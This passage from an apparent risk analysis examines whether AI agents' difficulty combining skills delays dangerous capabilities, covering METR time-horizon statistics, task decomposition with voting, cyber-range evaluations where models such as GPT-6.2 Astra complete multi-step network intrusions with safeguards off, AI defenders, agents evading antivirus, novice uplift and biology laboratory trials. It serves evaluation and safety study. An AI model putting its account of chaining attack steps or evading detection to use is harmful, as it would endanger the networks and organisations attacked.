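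METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals to do most of them and estimates the time for the rest. Each agent then attempts each task several times, and a program scores the results. METR fits this curve to each model:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human expert needs, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

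METR's typical long task resembles debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what came before. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. Its time horizon therefore partly reflects how well a model combines skills, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the number of dependent steps, since a long task may also contain harder steps than a short one.

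Progress by this measure has been fast. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, puts the horizon's doubling time at about 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives that figure a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide mainly because the collection has few long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, METR had measured human times for just five of those, and none takes more than 30 hours. When a model can do nearly all the tasks, there are few failures from which to estimate the task length at which its success rate drops to half.

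The fitted curve is also sensitive to results that should hardly matter. METR recalculated Opus 4.6's 50% horizon as if the model had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. The horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this hypothetical model is better than the real one, because removing the occasional failures on easy tasks made the curve steeper. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public lowered the estimate to about 7 hours. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this collection of tasks.

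METR updated its time horizon plot on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026), citing The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, puts the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a working week and the doubling time at 3.6 months.

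The growth rate of time horizons is better established than the horizon of any one model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the human completion times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. This result helps the delay view, which depends more on the growth rate than on any single model's horizon.

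Equal growth in the time horizon doesn't always mean equal growth in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI systems than two-minute ones, but that beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

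A model with a 50% horizon of two hours may reliably succeed at some two-hour tasks and reliably fail at others. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who can easily retry would gain a lot on the tasks with mixed results and probably little on those the model always failed.

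### Whether the risk of failure changes during a task

A model's 80% horizon is much shorter than its 50% horizon. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the Oxford researcher Toby Ord proposed that this is because an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by the time a human would need. Its success rate would then fall exponentially with task length, and its 50% horizon would be its half-life. Under this model, an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

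Ord suggested that long tasks consist of many smaller ones that all have to succeed, and that agents recover poorly from mistakes. If so, the 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 32%, of the 50% horizon. METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet roughly agree with this, but its figures for later models do not, including those for GPT-5 collected in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025).

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon at a constant failure rate |
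|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 19 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | just over 1 hour | 3 hours 52 minutes |

In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, changed his mind. ("Hazard rate" is the statisticians' term for the failure rate within a task.) A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a curve that lets the rate change:

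chance of success = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

The number s sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if κ is 1, falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1, and rises if κ is above 1. The estimated κ was below 1 for every model and typically about 0.6, compared with 0.37 for people. Newer models had lower failure rates throughout, but about the same κ as older ones.

The difference between a constant and a falling failure rate matters most far from the 50 percent horizon. For a model with a 12-hour horizon, a constant failure rate implies 99 percent success on tasks of about 10 minutes and 6 percent success on tasks of 48 hours. If κ is 0.6, the model reaches 99 percent only on tasks of about 37 seconds, but succeeds at 20 percent of the 48-hour tasks. A falling rate would therefore make very long hazardous projects more feasible for an attacker who can tolerate many failures, but less feasible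 for one who can't tolerate any.

METR's curve and the new one fit the data about equally well, but their estimates of the 99% horizon differ by a factor of 20. METR (2026) explains that it doesn't measure that horizon directly because doing so would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would appear to be zero.

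Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that a curve like METR's cannot reveal whether the failure rate falls during a task, because it compares different tasks, some easier than others. Suppose that half the tasks of every length are easy and half are hard. For each hour of a task, the agent has a constant 90 percent chance of getting through if the task is easy and a constant 10 percent chance if it is hard.

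| Task length | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 81% | 1% | 41% |
| 3 hours | 72.9% | 0.1% | 36.5% |

In the last column, the agent's chance of failing falls from 50 percent in the first hour to 18 percent in the second and 11 percent in the third because hardly any hard tasks remain among the successes at longer lengths, not because the agent becomes safer the longer it works. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao proves the stronger result that even a failure rate that rises within every task can produce the same curve, given the right mixture of easy and hard tasks.

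Repeated attempts at the same task provide some of the missing information. In the example, two separate attempts at a one-hour task both succeed 41 percent of the time, as does a single attempt at a two-hour task. The two percentages always match if the failure rate within each task is constant. If double successes are more common than successes on the two-hour task, the failure rate is rising. Zhao applied a version of this comparison to METR's data and found no evidence of a falling failure rate. In METR's older data, the results for all five of the strongest models pointed to a rising one. In the newer data, the results did so for only three of the five models that Zhao could test with attempts made at different times.

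This method still assumes that the beginning of a long task is as hard as the same work in a short task. Suppose an agent succeeds at 50 percent of one-hour tasks and 25 percent of two-hour tasks. If the assumption holds, it has a 50 percent chance of failing in each hour of a two-hour task. But it might instead get through the first hour of the two-hour tasks only 40 percent of the time, and then complete 62.5 percent of the tasks that remain. Its failure rate would then drop from 60 percent in the first hour to 37.5 percent in the second, but it would still succeed at 25 percent of the two-hour tasks, so a record of final results could not distinguish the two cases.

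Zhao tested the assumption by giving models the same steps within a shorter and a longer task. The model starts with a number and repeatedly multiplies it by the next entry in one list and adds the next entry in another. For example, starting from 2, multiplying by 3 and adding 1 gives 7. The 24-step problems were the first half of the 48-step ones. Qwen3-8B, reasoning in writing, tried 100 problems eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts when the task ended there, but in 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48.

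Three further experiments, each with new problems, gave the same result. One used another open model, gpt-oss-20b, whose accuracy on the first 48 steps was about 32 percentage points lower when the task had 96 steps. Longer lists in the prompt were the largest cause of the drop for both models. For Qwen3-8B, they added only 144 tokens, a tiny fraction of what such a model can read. In the longer tasks, at least some problems also had a higher failure rate in the second half than in the first.

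Both models are small, and the arithmetic is far from an agent's usual work, so the effect may not appear in METR's tasks. If it does, tests of short tasks overestimate how well a model does the same work within a long project, for a reason the compounding formula leaves out. But the effect seems easy to avoid. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct 24th value, its failure rate returned to the level of a short task.

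### Splitting the work and voting on each step

Meyerson and colleagues' million-move solution to the Towers of Hanoi is an extreme example of this idea. It treats every move as a new task, so the model's input never includes a long record or its own past errors. Voting then removes most of the remaining errors.

A short calculation shows why voting is so effective. Suppose each vote is right with probability p, and the program accepts an answer once it leads by v votes. Even if all the wrong votes go to the same rival, the chance of accepting a wrong answer is

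1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))^v)

If p is 99 percent, the chance of solving the puzzle of just over a million moves flawlessly without voting is effectively zero. Requiring a lead of three votes reduces errors to about one move in a million and raises that chance to about 34 percent. A lead of four votes raises it to about 99 percent and takes little more than four votes per move. Each extra vote in the required lead makes errors about a hundred times rarer, so a much longer task needs only a slightly larger lead.

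The method needs many more votes when the model is less likely to choose the right move. If p is 60 percent, the same puzzle requires a lead of about 46 votes, which takes roughly 230 votes per move. If the model usually makes the same mistake at some step, voting selects that mistake. Voting only at the end also helps much less. When Sinha and colleagues took majority votes on the final totals in their adding task, the length that models could handle increased only slightly.

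The solution to the puzzle therefore refutes one version of the limit view, in which imperfect steps make very long chains impossible. But someone has to know how to divide the task. Length would do little to stop a model from completing a hazardous project that someone has already broken down in this way, but it would keep most of its protective effect if nobody knows how to break the project down.

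### Larger budgets and consistency

Agents can also get further on a task with more computing power. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026, with a limit of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, depending on the test. When the text grew too long, the model replaced the older parts with a summary. It could submit new answers repeatedly, and in half the attempts it learned whether each answer was right.

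On FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, raising the token budget from the usual 1 million to 10 million increased scores by 11.7 percentage points on average, though the researchers used only 12 problems. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge in many fields, rose by a similar amount when the budget increased from 64,000 tokens to 5 million. Scores on two software tests rose by hardly more than a point, but evaluators already run those tests with large budgets. Scores on a medical test did not improve noticeably.

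Feedback made a large difference on some tests. Repeated submissions added 25 points on Humanity's Last Exam when the model learned whether each answer was right, and 9 points when it did not. Even the 9-point gain may exaggerate what a user would get, because McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if any submission was correct. A model can replace a right answer with a wrong one, and scores fell on most of the tests when the researchers counted only the first or last submission.

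Newer models generally made better use of large budgets. They solved harder tasks than older models, and on five of the six task sets compared, they also solved the tasks within their reach more consistently. A model that fails a dangerous task on a small budget may therefore already be able to do it on a larger one. Evaluators who give every generation of models the same small budget could miss some of the progress that the delay view predicts.

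Models can still be inconsistent from one attempt to the next. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data which found that the task length at which a model has an even chance of succeeding in all four of four attempts is, on average, about 42 percent of its ordinary 50% horizon. METR also notes that models occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy. Long projects include many easy steps, and an agent that fails one without noticing may fail the whole project.

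### Work with and without a checkable answer

Most of these measurements come from tasks that a program can check. Newsroom America reports that METR's November update also included tasks that depend on judgment, and that models were weaker at these than at coding. In one task, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

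The contrast comes partly from training. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, so models have had much more practice at mathematics and programming than at choosing a research direction. The way evaluators score results may also contribute. METR has found that agents do much worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program checks it against fixed criteria, so its time horizons probably overstate what agents can do on less clearly defined tasks.

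Poor results on two kinds of task can't show that the weakness is permanent. For now, they are better evidence than task length is that weakness at combining skills limits the hazards benign skills can form. The weakness gives less protection when the user is an expert who can choose a promising approach and recognise a bad result, because that user needs the agent mainly for the parts that a program can check.

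## Simulated cyberattacks that require many skills

Breaking into a computer network is a long task that combines many skills, each benign on its own, and success is easy to check. It is therefore a good test of how long language models' weakness at combining skills protects against a hazard.

### Puzzles and ranges

Evaluators first tested models' hacking ability with capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve hidden text called a flag. A puzzle usually tests a narrow skill, such as working out what a program does without seeing its source code.

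A cyber range is a simulated network of many machines. The model has to find out what the network contains, decide what to try first, and use what it gains on one machine to reach the next. It may have every skill this takes and still fail, perhaps by spending its time on the wrong machine or overlooking something it will need later. The difference between a model's scores on puzzles and on ranges therefore resembles a compositionality gap, but only roughly, because evaluators rarely test every step separately and one step may be harder than any of the puzzles.

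Irregular, a company that evaluates models' cyber abilities, describes these failures in *CyScenarioBench*, its account of multi-stage tests. Models often do well on separate tasks but fail when they have to put them in order, choose between branches or fix their own errors. They may also act on wrong assumptions about the network's current state. Irregular argues that tests of single tasks underestimate risk because they hide such failures, but hiding failures would make those tests overestimate what a model can do.

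Single-task tests can still underestimate how fast the danger is growing. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares two OpenAI models on both kinds of test:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Single tasks: attacks on simulated networks | 94% | 100% |
| Single tasks: finding and exploiting software flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Single tasks: evasion | 51% | 52% |
| Multi-stage scenarios | 27% | 59% |

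The newer model had little room to improve on the first two kinds of single task, but its success rate on whole scenarios more than doubled. It succeeded at least once on nine of the ten scenarios.

If a scenario needed one task of each kind and combining them added no difficulty, a model's success rate on scenarios would be the product of its success rates on the three kinds of task. That product is 41 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, which did worse than this on scenarios, and 52 percent for GPT-6 Astra, which did slightly better. The estimate is crude because real scenarios need different mixtures of tasks, so it can't show exactly how much composition improved. But it suggests that better single skills were not the only reason the newer model did better on scenarios.

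### The Last Ones

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a range called The Last Ones, which simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps, from first surveying the network to taking full control of it, and AISI estimates that it would take a person about 20 hours.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. It completed all 32 steps of the range in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

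The puzzle score predicts the range score poorly. If Mythos Preview had a 73 percent chance of completing each step and could not retry, it would finish all 32 steps about once in 24,000 attempts. Most steps in the range must be much easier than an expert puzzle, or the model must recover from many of its failures.

One can also work backwards from the result. Suppose that the chance of getting past a step, including any retries, is always p, and that a run ends at the first step the model cannot pass. A 30 percent completion rate requires p³² = 0.3, so p is about 96.3 percent. The average number of steps completed would then be

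p + p² + … + p³² ≈ 18

Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps across ten runs. Its three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 total steps, so the seven failed runs averaged about 18. The formula predicts about 12, so the failed runs got further than they would have if every step were equally difficult.

Perhaps the early steps are easy and a few later ones stop most runs. The results for Opus 4.6 also fit this explanation. If all steps were equally difficult, a model that completed 16 steps on average would finish about 22 percent of its runs, but Opus 4.6 finished none of its ten.

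If so, average progress through the range would give better warning of a sudden improvement than the completion rate.

Ten runs are too few to establish that the steps differ in this way. A model with a constant 97.6 percent chance of completing each step would average 22 steps and finish 46 percent of its runs. It would finish three or fewer of ten runs about a quarter of the time. By the same calculation, Opus 4.6 would have about a 9 percent chance of finishing none of its ten runs. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true completion rate from about 7 to 65 percent.

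The results also depend on how many tokens AISI allowed. Each attempt could use up to 100 million, and Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit. The other models also got further with more tokens.

Mythos Preview could not complete AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck on the parts that involve ordinary computers, so the failure is weak evidence of how well it would have handled the industrial equipment.

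AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model soon completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The rise from three to six completions of The Last Ones could be luck, since a newer version that was no better would still gain at least three completions about 18 percent of the time. Completing Cooling Tower at all is clearer evidence of progress. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

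### The length of single tasks

AISI also measures how long a self-contained security task can be before a model's success rate falls below 80 percent. This measure resembles METR's time horizon but uses a stricter threshold and covers only cyber tasks. For example, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, and the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

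These tasks have since become too easy to measure the best models. AISI's collection has six tasks that take between eight and 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI limited it to 2.5 million tokens per task. GPT-5.5 solved five every time under the same limit, and the sixth every time when AISI removed the limit.

GPT-5.5 therefore succeeded almost every time on single tasks of up to 12 hours but completed only three of ten attempts at a 20-hour range, where it could use up to 40 times as many tokens. Length alone is unlikely to explain the gap. If a model solves 95 percent of 10-hour tasks and its failure rate depends only on length, it should solve about 90 percent of 20-hour tasks. Six tasks are a small sample, and the 20-hour figure is an estimate, but the gap is good evidence that combining steps was still an obstacle for leading models in the spring of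 2026.

### Unreliable chains in mid-2026

A larger set of ranges produced similar results. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI agents on two stages of an attack. The first was finding 110 weaknesses in 15 real web applications, and the second was spreading through eight simulated company networks from an initial entry point.

GPT-5.5 did best, solving 16.1 percent of the web tasks and 31.7 percent of the network tasks. Its results varied widely between runs. When the researchers counted a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded, the figures rose to 28.2 and 43.9 percent.

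Success on the web tasks fell with depth. GPT-5.5 found 35 percent of the weaknesses two interactions away from the starting page, but 11 percent of those six away. This fits each extra interaction cutting the chance of success by about a quarter. The deeper weaknesses may also have been harder in other ways.

In the networks, agents wasted many steps on machines that had nothing to exploit. In one typical failure, they took over the first system in a chain but did not search it properly for information that would lead them to the next. Liu and colleagues contrast this with experienced testers, who treat the first success as only the beginning. The agents had shown that they could perform individual steps, so this looks like a failure to see how the steps fit together. That was also the main weakness that remained in the mathematics tests when models wrote out their reasoning.

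Hints about where to look raised GPT-5.5's scores to 33.0 percent on the web tasks and 46.3 percent in the networks. Even then, the best agent failed more than half the tasks, so poor planning was not its only problem.

### Zero Energy

AISI and the security company SpecterOps then built a much harder range called Zero Energy. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research and follows many standard defensive practices. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. AISI built a route to the goal into its earlier ranges but not into this one.

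AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models succeeded in every completed run. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. AISI took five months to build the range, and AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected it to last much longer.

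Twelve successes in 12 runs are much stronger evidence of reliability than three in ten. A model with a true success rate of 78 percent would have only about a 5 percent chance of succeeding in all 12. Even a 78 percent success rate on a chain of 32 steps would require about 99.2 percent accuracy per step. The models also worked for a long time without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*.

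A test's limits can affect its result. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so Liu and colleagues' two-hour limit would have stopped all of its runs. AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens for single tasks is about 3 percent of what the median run used. AISI acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might also have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

Earlier results left open the possibility that models can carry out long plans but cannot make them. Zero Energy bears directly on this question because the agents received only the final objective and had to work out the steps themselves. AISI found that they formed and tested hypotheses, combined what they had learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. It had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

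OpenAI includes this kind of ability in its definition of "Critical" cyber capability, the highest level in its safety framework. A model reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower. AISI thinks its results support the Critical rating for the two newer models.

The test has several important limitations. The one that matters most for composition is that a setup error gave the models access to internal systems from the beginning, when they were supposed to start outside the protected part of the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the models still had no login details, but were in a similar position to an attacker who had already got in. The runs therefore don't show that the models could have completed the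 longer chain that AISI intended. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards against helping with cyberattacks, so the results show what the models can do, rather than what a member of the public can get them to do. Refusals can considerably affect such tests. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 4.7 stopped 12 trials on safety grounds, and the researchers excluded those trials from its score.

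In other respects, the network was easier to attack than some real ones. It was missing recent security updates, and AISI had turned off one protection because it did not work well in the simulation. It had no cloud services and no real users, which made it simpler to navigate but removed some ways in. Automated security software was running, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders and responding to them.

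Irregular found a limit that Zero Energy did not. It gave GPT-6 Astra 226 challenges involving current, real products with no planted weaknesses. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but neither solved any in the hardest group. The two results are compatible because a company network contains many products and one weak product may be enough for an attack to succeed, whereas each of Irregular's challenges specifies the target.

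### What defenders change

A model that can combine all the steps of an attack may still fail if someone is trying to stop it. Suppose that defenders have a chance c of catching the attacker at each step. Even an attacker that never makes a mistake then completes k steps with probability

(1 − c)^k

If c is 5 percent, the attacker completes a 5-step attack 77 percent of the time but a 32-step attack only 19 percent. Long attacks are therefore easier to stop than short ones, even if the attacker combines skills well.

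*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) compares the same attacks with and without AI defenders. The defenders could strengthen the machines' security, watch for intrusions and respond during an attack. Depending on the cyber range, the attacking agent achieved 41 to 100 percent of its objectives without defenders and 0 to 55 percent with them.

In two simulated networks of 6 and 30 machines, the most effective defence reduced the attacker's success from 100 percent to zero. In a military scenario, the attacker took over all 16 machines when they were undefended and none when they were defended. In a company scenario, which was harder to protect, the defender slowed the attacker to about a third of its previous speed and reduced the number of machines it took over by 45 percent.

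The quality of the defender mattered too. A smaller model defending the company scenario detected the attacker ten times faster than the larger one had, but it failed to replace stolen passwords and locked itself out. The attacker took control of 11 of the 13 machines, the same number as with no defender.

These results probably show defenders at close to their best. In one arrangement, a single defending agent had full control of every machine, which few organisations would allow. In the 6- and 30-machine networks, the defender had to hold out for only an hour per session. Also, most of the researchers work for companies that sell security products or simulated networks.

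In practice, attackers may be able to use AI more freely than defenders. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, has warned of this. An organisation has to make sure that an automated defender does not interrupt the organisation's work, whereas an attacker has much less reason to worry about causing damage.

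How long defenders can offer this protection depends partly on how well models learn to evade them. GPT-6 Astra was hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at Irregular's evasion tasks, although it was much better at whole scenarios. The agents that Liu and colleagues tested could get around antivirus software, but they repeatedly triggered decoy systems and left warnings in the logs that defenders read. Models had little reason to avoid detection in The Last Ones, because AISI did not penalise them for actions that would set off an alarm. A test with penalties might show that models can be stealthier when they need to be, or that stealth makes the attack much harder to complete.

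### Novices with agents

People with little security knowledge depend most on a model's ability to combine skills. The research organisation RAND first gave people eight hours to solve a set of capture-the-flag puzzles with access to the leading chatbots of August 2025. The chatbots provided no statistically significant advantage, and even people with some technical background almost never solved the harder puzzles.

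Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues then gave the same puzzles to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent (*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, 2026). Using models available in April 2026, it solved every one in less than an hour, for under $20 in total. The instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the researchers intervened only when a program stopped responding.

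The puzzles are much shorter than a range, so this does not show that a novice could carry out a whole attack. The models had also improved since the first study, so it is impossible to say how much of the difference came from using an agent. But the switch from chatbots to agents matters for composition. A person with a chatbot has to choose among its suggestions, run them, interpret the errors and decide what to do next. An agent does all of this itself, so the user's difficulty in combining the steps no longer protects the target.

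Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model use progress that another model had made earlier on the same system. In most range experiments, every attempt starts from the beginning. If a failed attack on a real network leaves some access behind, a later one can start from there, so no single run has to complete the whole chain. Completion rates in ranges would then underestimate what a series of attempts could achieve.

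### How long the barrier lasted

AISI's results allow a rough estimate of how long models' weakness at combining skills delayed such attacks. Models first solved expert-level puzzles in about April 2025. A model first completed an attack on a weakly defended network a year later, in April 2026. Seven months after that, in AISI's November 2026 test, GPT-6.2 Astra reliably succeeded against a stronger network, Zero Energy, though the network had no active defenders and the attacker had an accidental head start.

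These intervals are approximate. A model can complete a range only after someone has built it, and Zero Energy was solved in its first test. An earlier model might have succeeded at the start of the year if AISI had found a better way to run it. On the other hand, the puzzles and the ranges may require somewhat different skills, in which case part of the year's delay came from skills that the models still lacked.

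This evidence fits the delay view much better than the limit view. Within months, models from the same developer went from failing every run to succeeding in every completed run, without being given a plan. GPT-5.6 Sol's high scores on single tasks would have been a better warning of this improvement than its complete failure on the range.

The remaining protection depends on the target. No published test has shown a model completing a long attack against a well-protected network with a skilled team actively defending it. Many organisations lack such defences, and attackers can choose among them. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, none of which relied on new weaknesses. For targets like these, the protection probably ends closer to the first completion of The Last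 Ones than to the defeat of Zero Energy.

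## Biology trials that compare single tasks with whole projects

Evaluators can watch a model attempt a whole attack in a simulated network. Whole biology projects are harder to test this way because people still do much of the work by hand, so a project can fail for reasons unrelated to how well the model combines skills.

Cells take days to grow, so feedback is also slow and retries help much less than in software. Someone who learns overnight whether an attempt worked can try at most 39 times in 39 working days. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 32 percent. Some know-how is also hard to write down. Judging whether cells look healthy, for example, is easier to learn by watching than by reading.

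### Novices in a laboratory

An uplift trial compares what people achieve with and without a model's help. The largest public one in a biology laboratory is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The team, mostly from the research organisation Active Site, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mainly undergraduates, for eight weeks of four-hour sessions. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the web and the leading models of mid-2025, with safety filters off, and the other 76 to use only the web.

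Together, the five tasks resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and they could try as often as they liked. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Outcome | Web and models | Web only |
|---|---|---|
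| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Grew cells successfully | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) |

The models seem to have helped with parts of the work. Participants who had them succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the model group had a higher completion rate on every step except the last one of DNA assembly.

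The trial can't establish a failure of composition, although better results on the parts and no better result on the whole are consistent with one. Hong and colleagues separated the tasks, so nobody had to produce the virus from DNA they had assembled themselves. Completing the core sequence meant passing three tests rather than joining three pieces of work into one project. The participants, rather than the models, also decided what to do with each answer.

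The number of completions was also very small. Of the people who grew cells successfully, 5 of 42 in the web group completed the other two core tasks, compared with 4 of 53 in the model group. If the true rate had been the same in both groups as in the web group, the model group would still have had four or fewer completions nearly a quarter of the time. The trial's 95 percent confidence interval for the completion rate with models runs from a quarter of the rate without them to 2.6 times that rate. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them, so their trial was too small for the rates they found.

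After the trial, the researchers also pooled the results from all five tasks and estimated that access to models makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

### Whether the physical work was the obstacle

Models had done far better on written tests. According to a METR note about the trial (2026), OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with models beat novices with only the web, and even experts, on biology tasks done at a computer. One possible explanation for the difference between these results and the laboratory's is manual skill.

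The details of the trial only partly support this. The researchers had expected growing cells to be difficult because it relies on unwritten know-how, yet more than half of the web group managed it. DNA assembly was much harder, and part of the difficulty arose before any hands-on work began. Models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants who used them made their first requests for materials sooner, but the requests were correct about as often as the web group's.

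However, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that people needed to watch some of the work being done. Novices may also have struggled to get good answers from the models. Heavier users were not detectably better at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have helped.

The trial gave participants a fully equipped laboratory, materials and test results, which made the work easier than a real project. But they could not study outside the sessions or ask anyone for help, which made it harder. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* concludes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate models' real-world effects.

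### Plans on paper

Anthropic ran two trials that asked people only for a written plan, with no physical work. It ran them for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the model's safety tests. The participants were biologists with PhD-level training but no background in weapons or defence, and they had up to 16 hours.

The task in one trial was to write a complete laboratory protocol for a difficult virology procedure that was already published. Graders used a 96-point scale that included 18 critical points, and an error at any one of these would make the whole procedure fail.

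| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Average critical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working as an agent | 5 | 4.0 |

Every protocol had critical errors, and the best one had two. The groups were small and their conditions differed. The Opus 4.5 group had four days to use its 16 hours and the later groups had three, which may be why Opus 4.5 appears to have done better than Opus 4.6.

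The Mythos Preview group averaged 4.3 errors, so it got about 76 percent of the 18 critical points right. If the points were independent, a protocol would have all 18 right about 0.7 percent of the time, compared with 0.03 percent for Opus 4.6. The chance of a flawless protocol may therefore have risen more than twentyfold between the two models, even though no protocol in the trial was flawless. On the same assumption, an even chance of a flawless protocol would require an average of about 0.7 errors.

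However, the errors may not be independent. All five of the agent's protocols had between three and five critical errors. With independent errors at the same average rate, all five would fall in that range only about 8 percent of the time. A narrow range is more likely if nearly every attempt goes wrong at the same few points. In that case the obstacle would be a few gaps in knowledge or judgment. A better model might fix those gaps, but writing more protocols would not.

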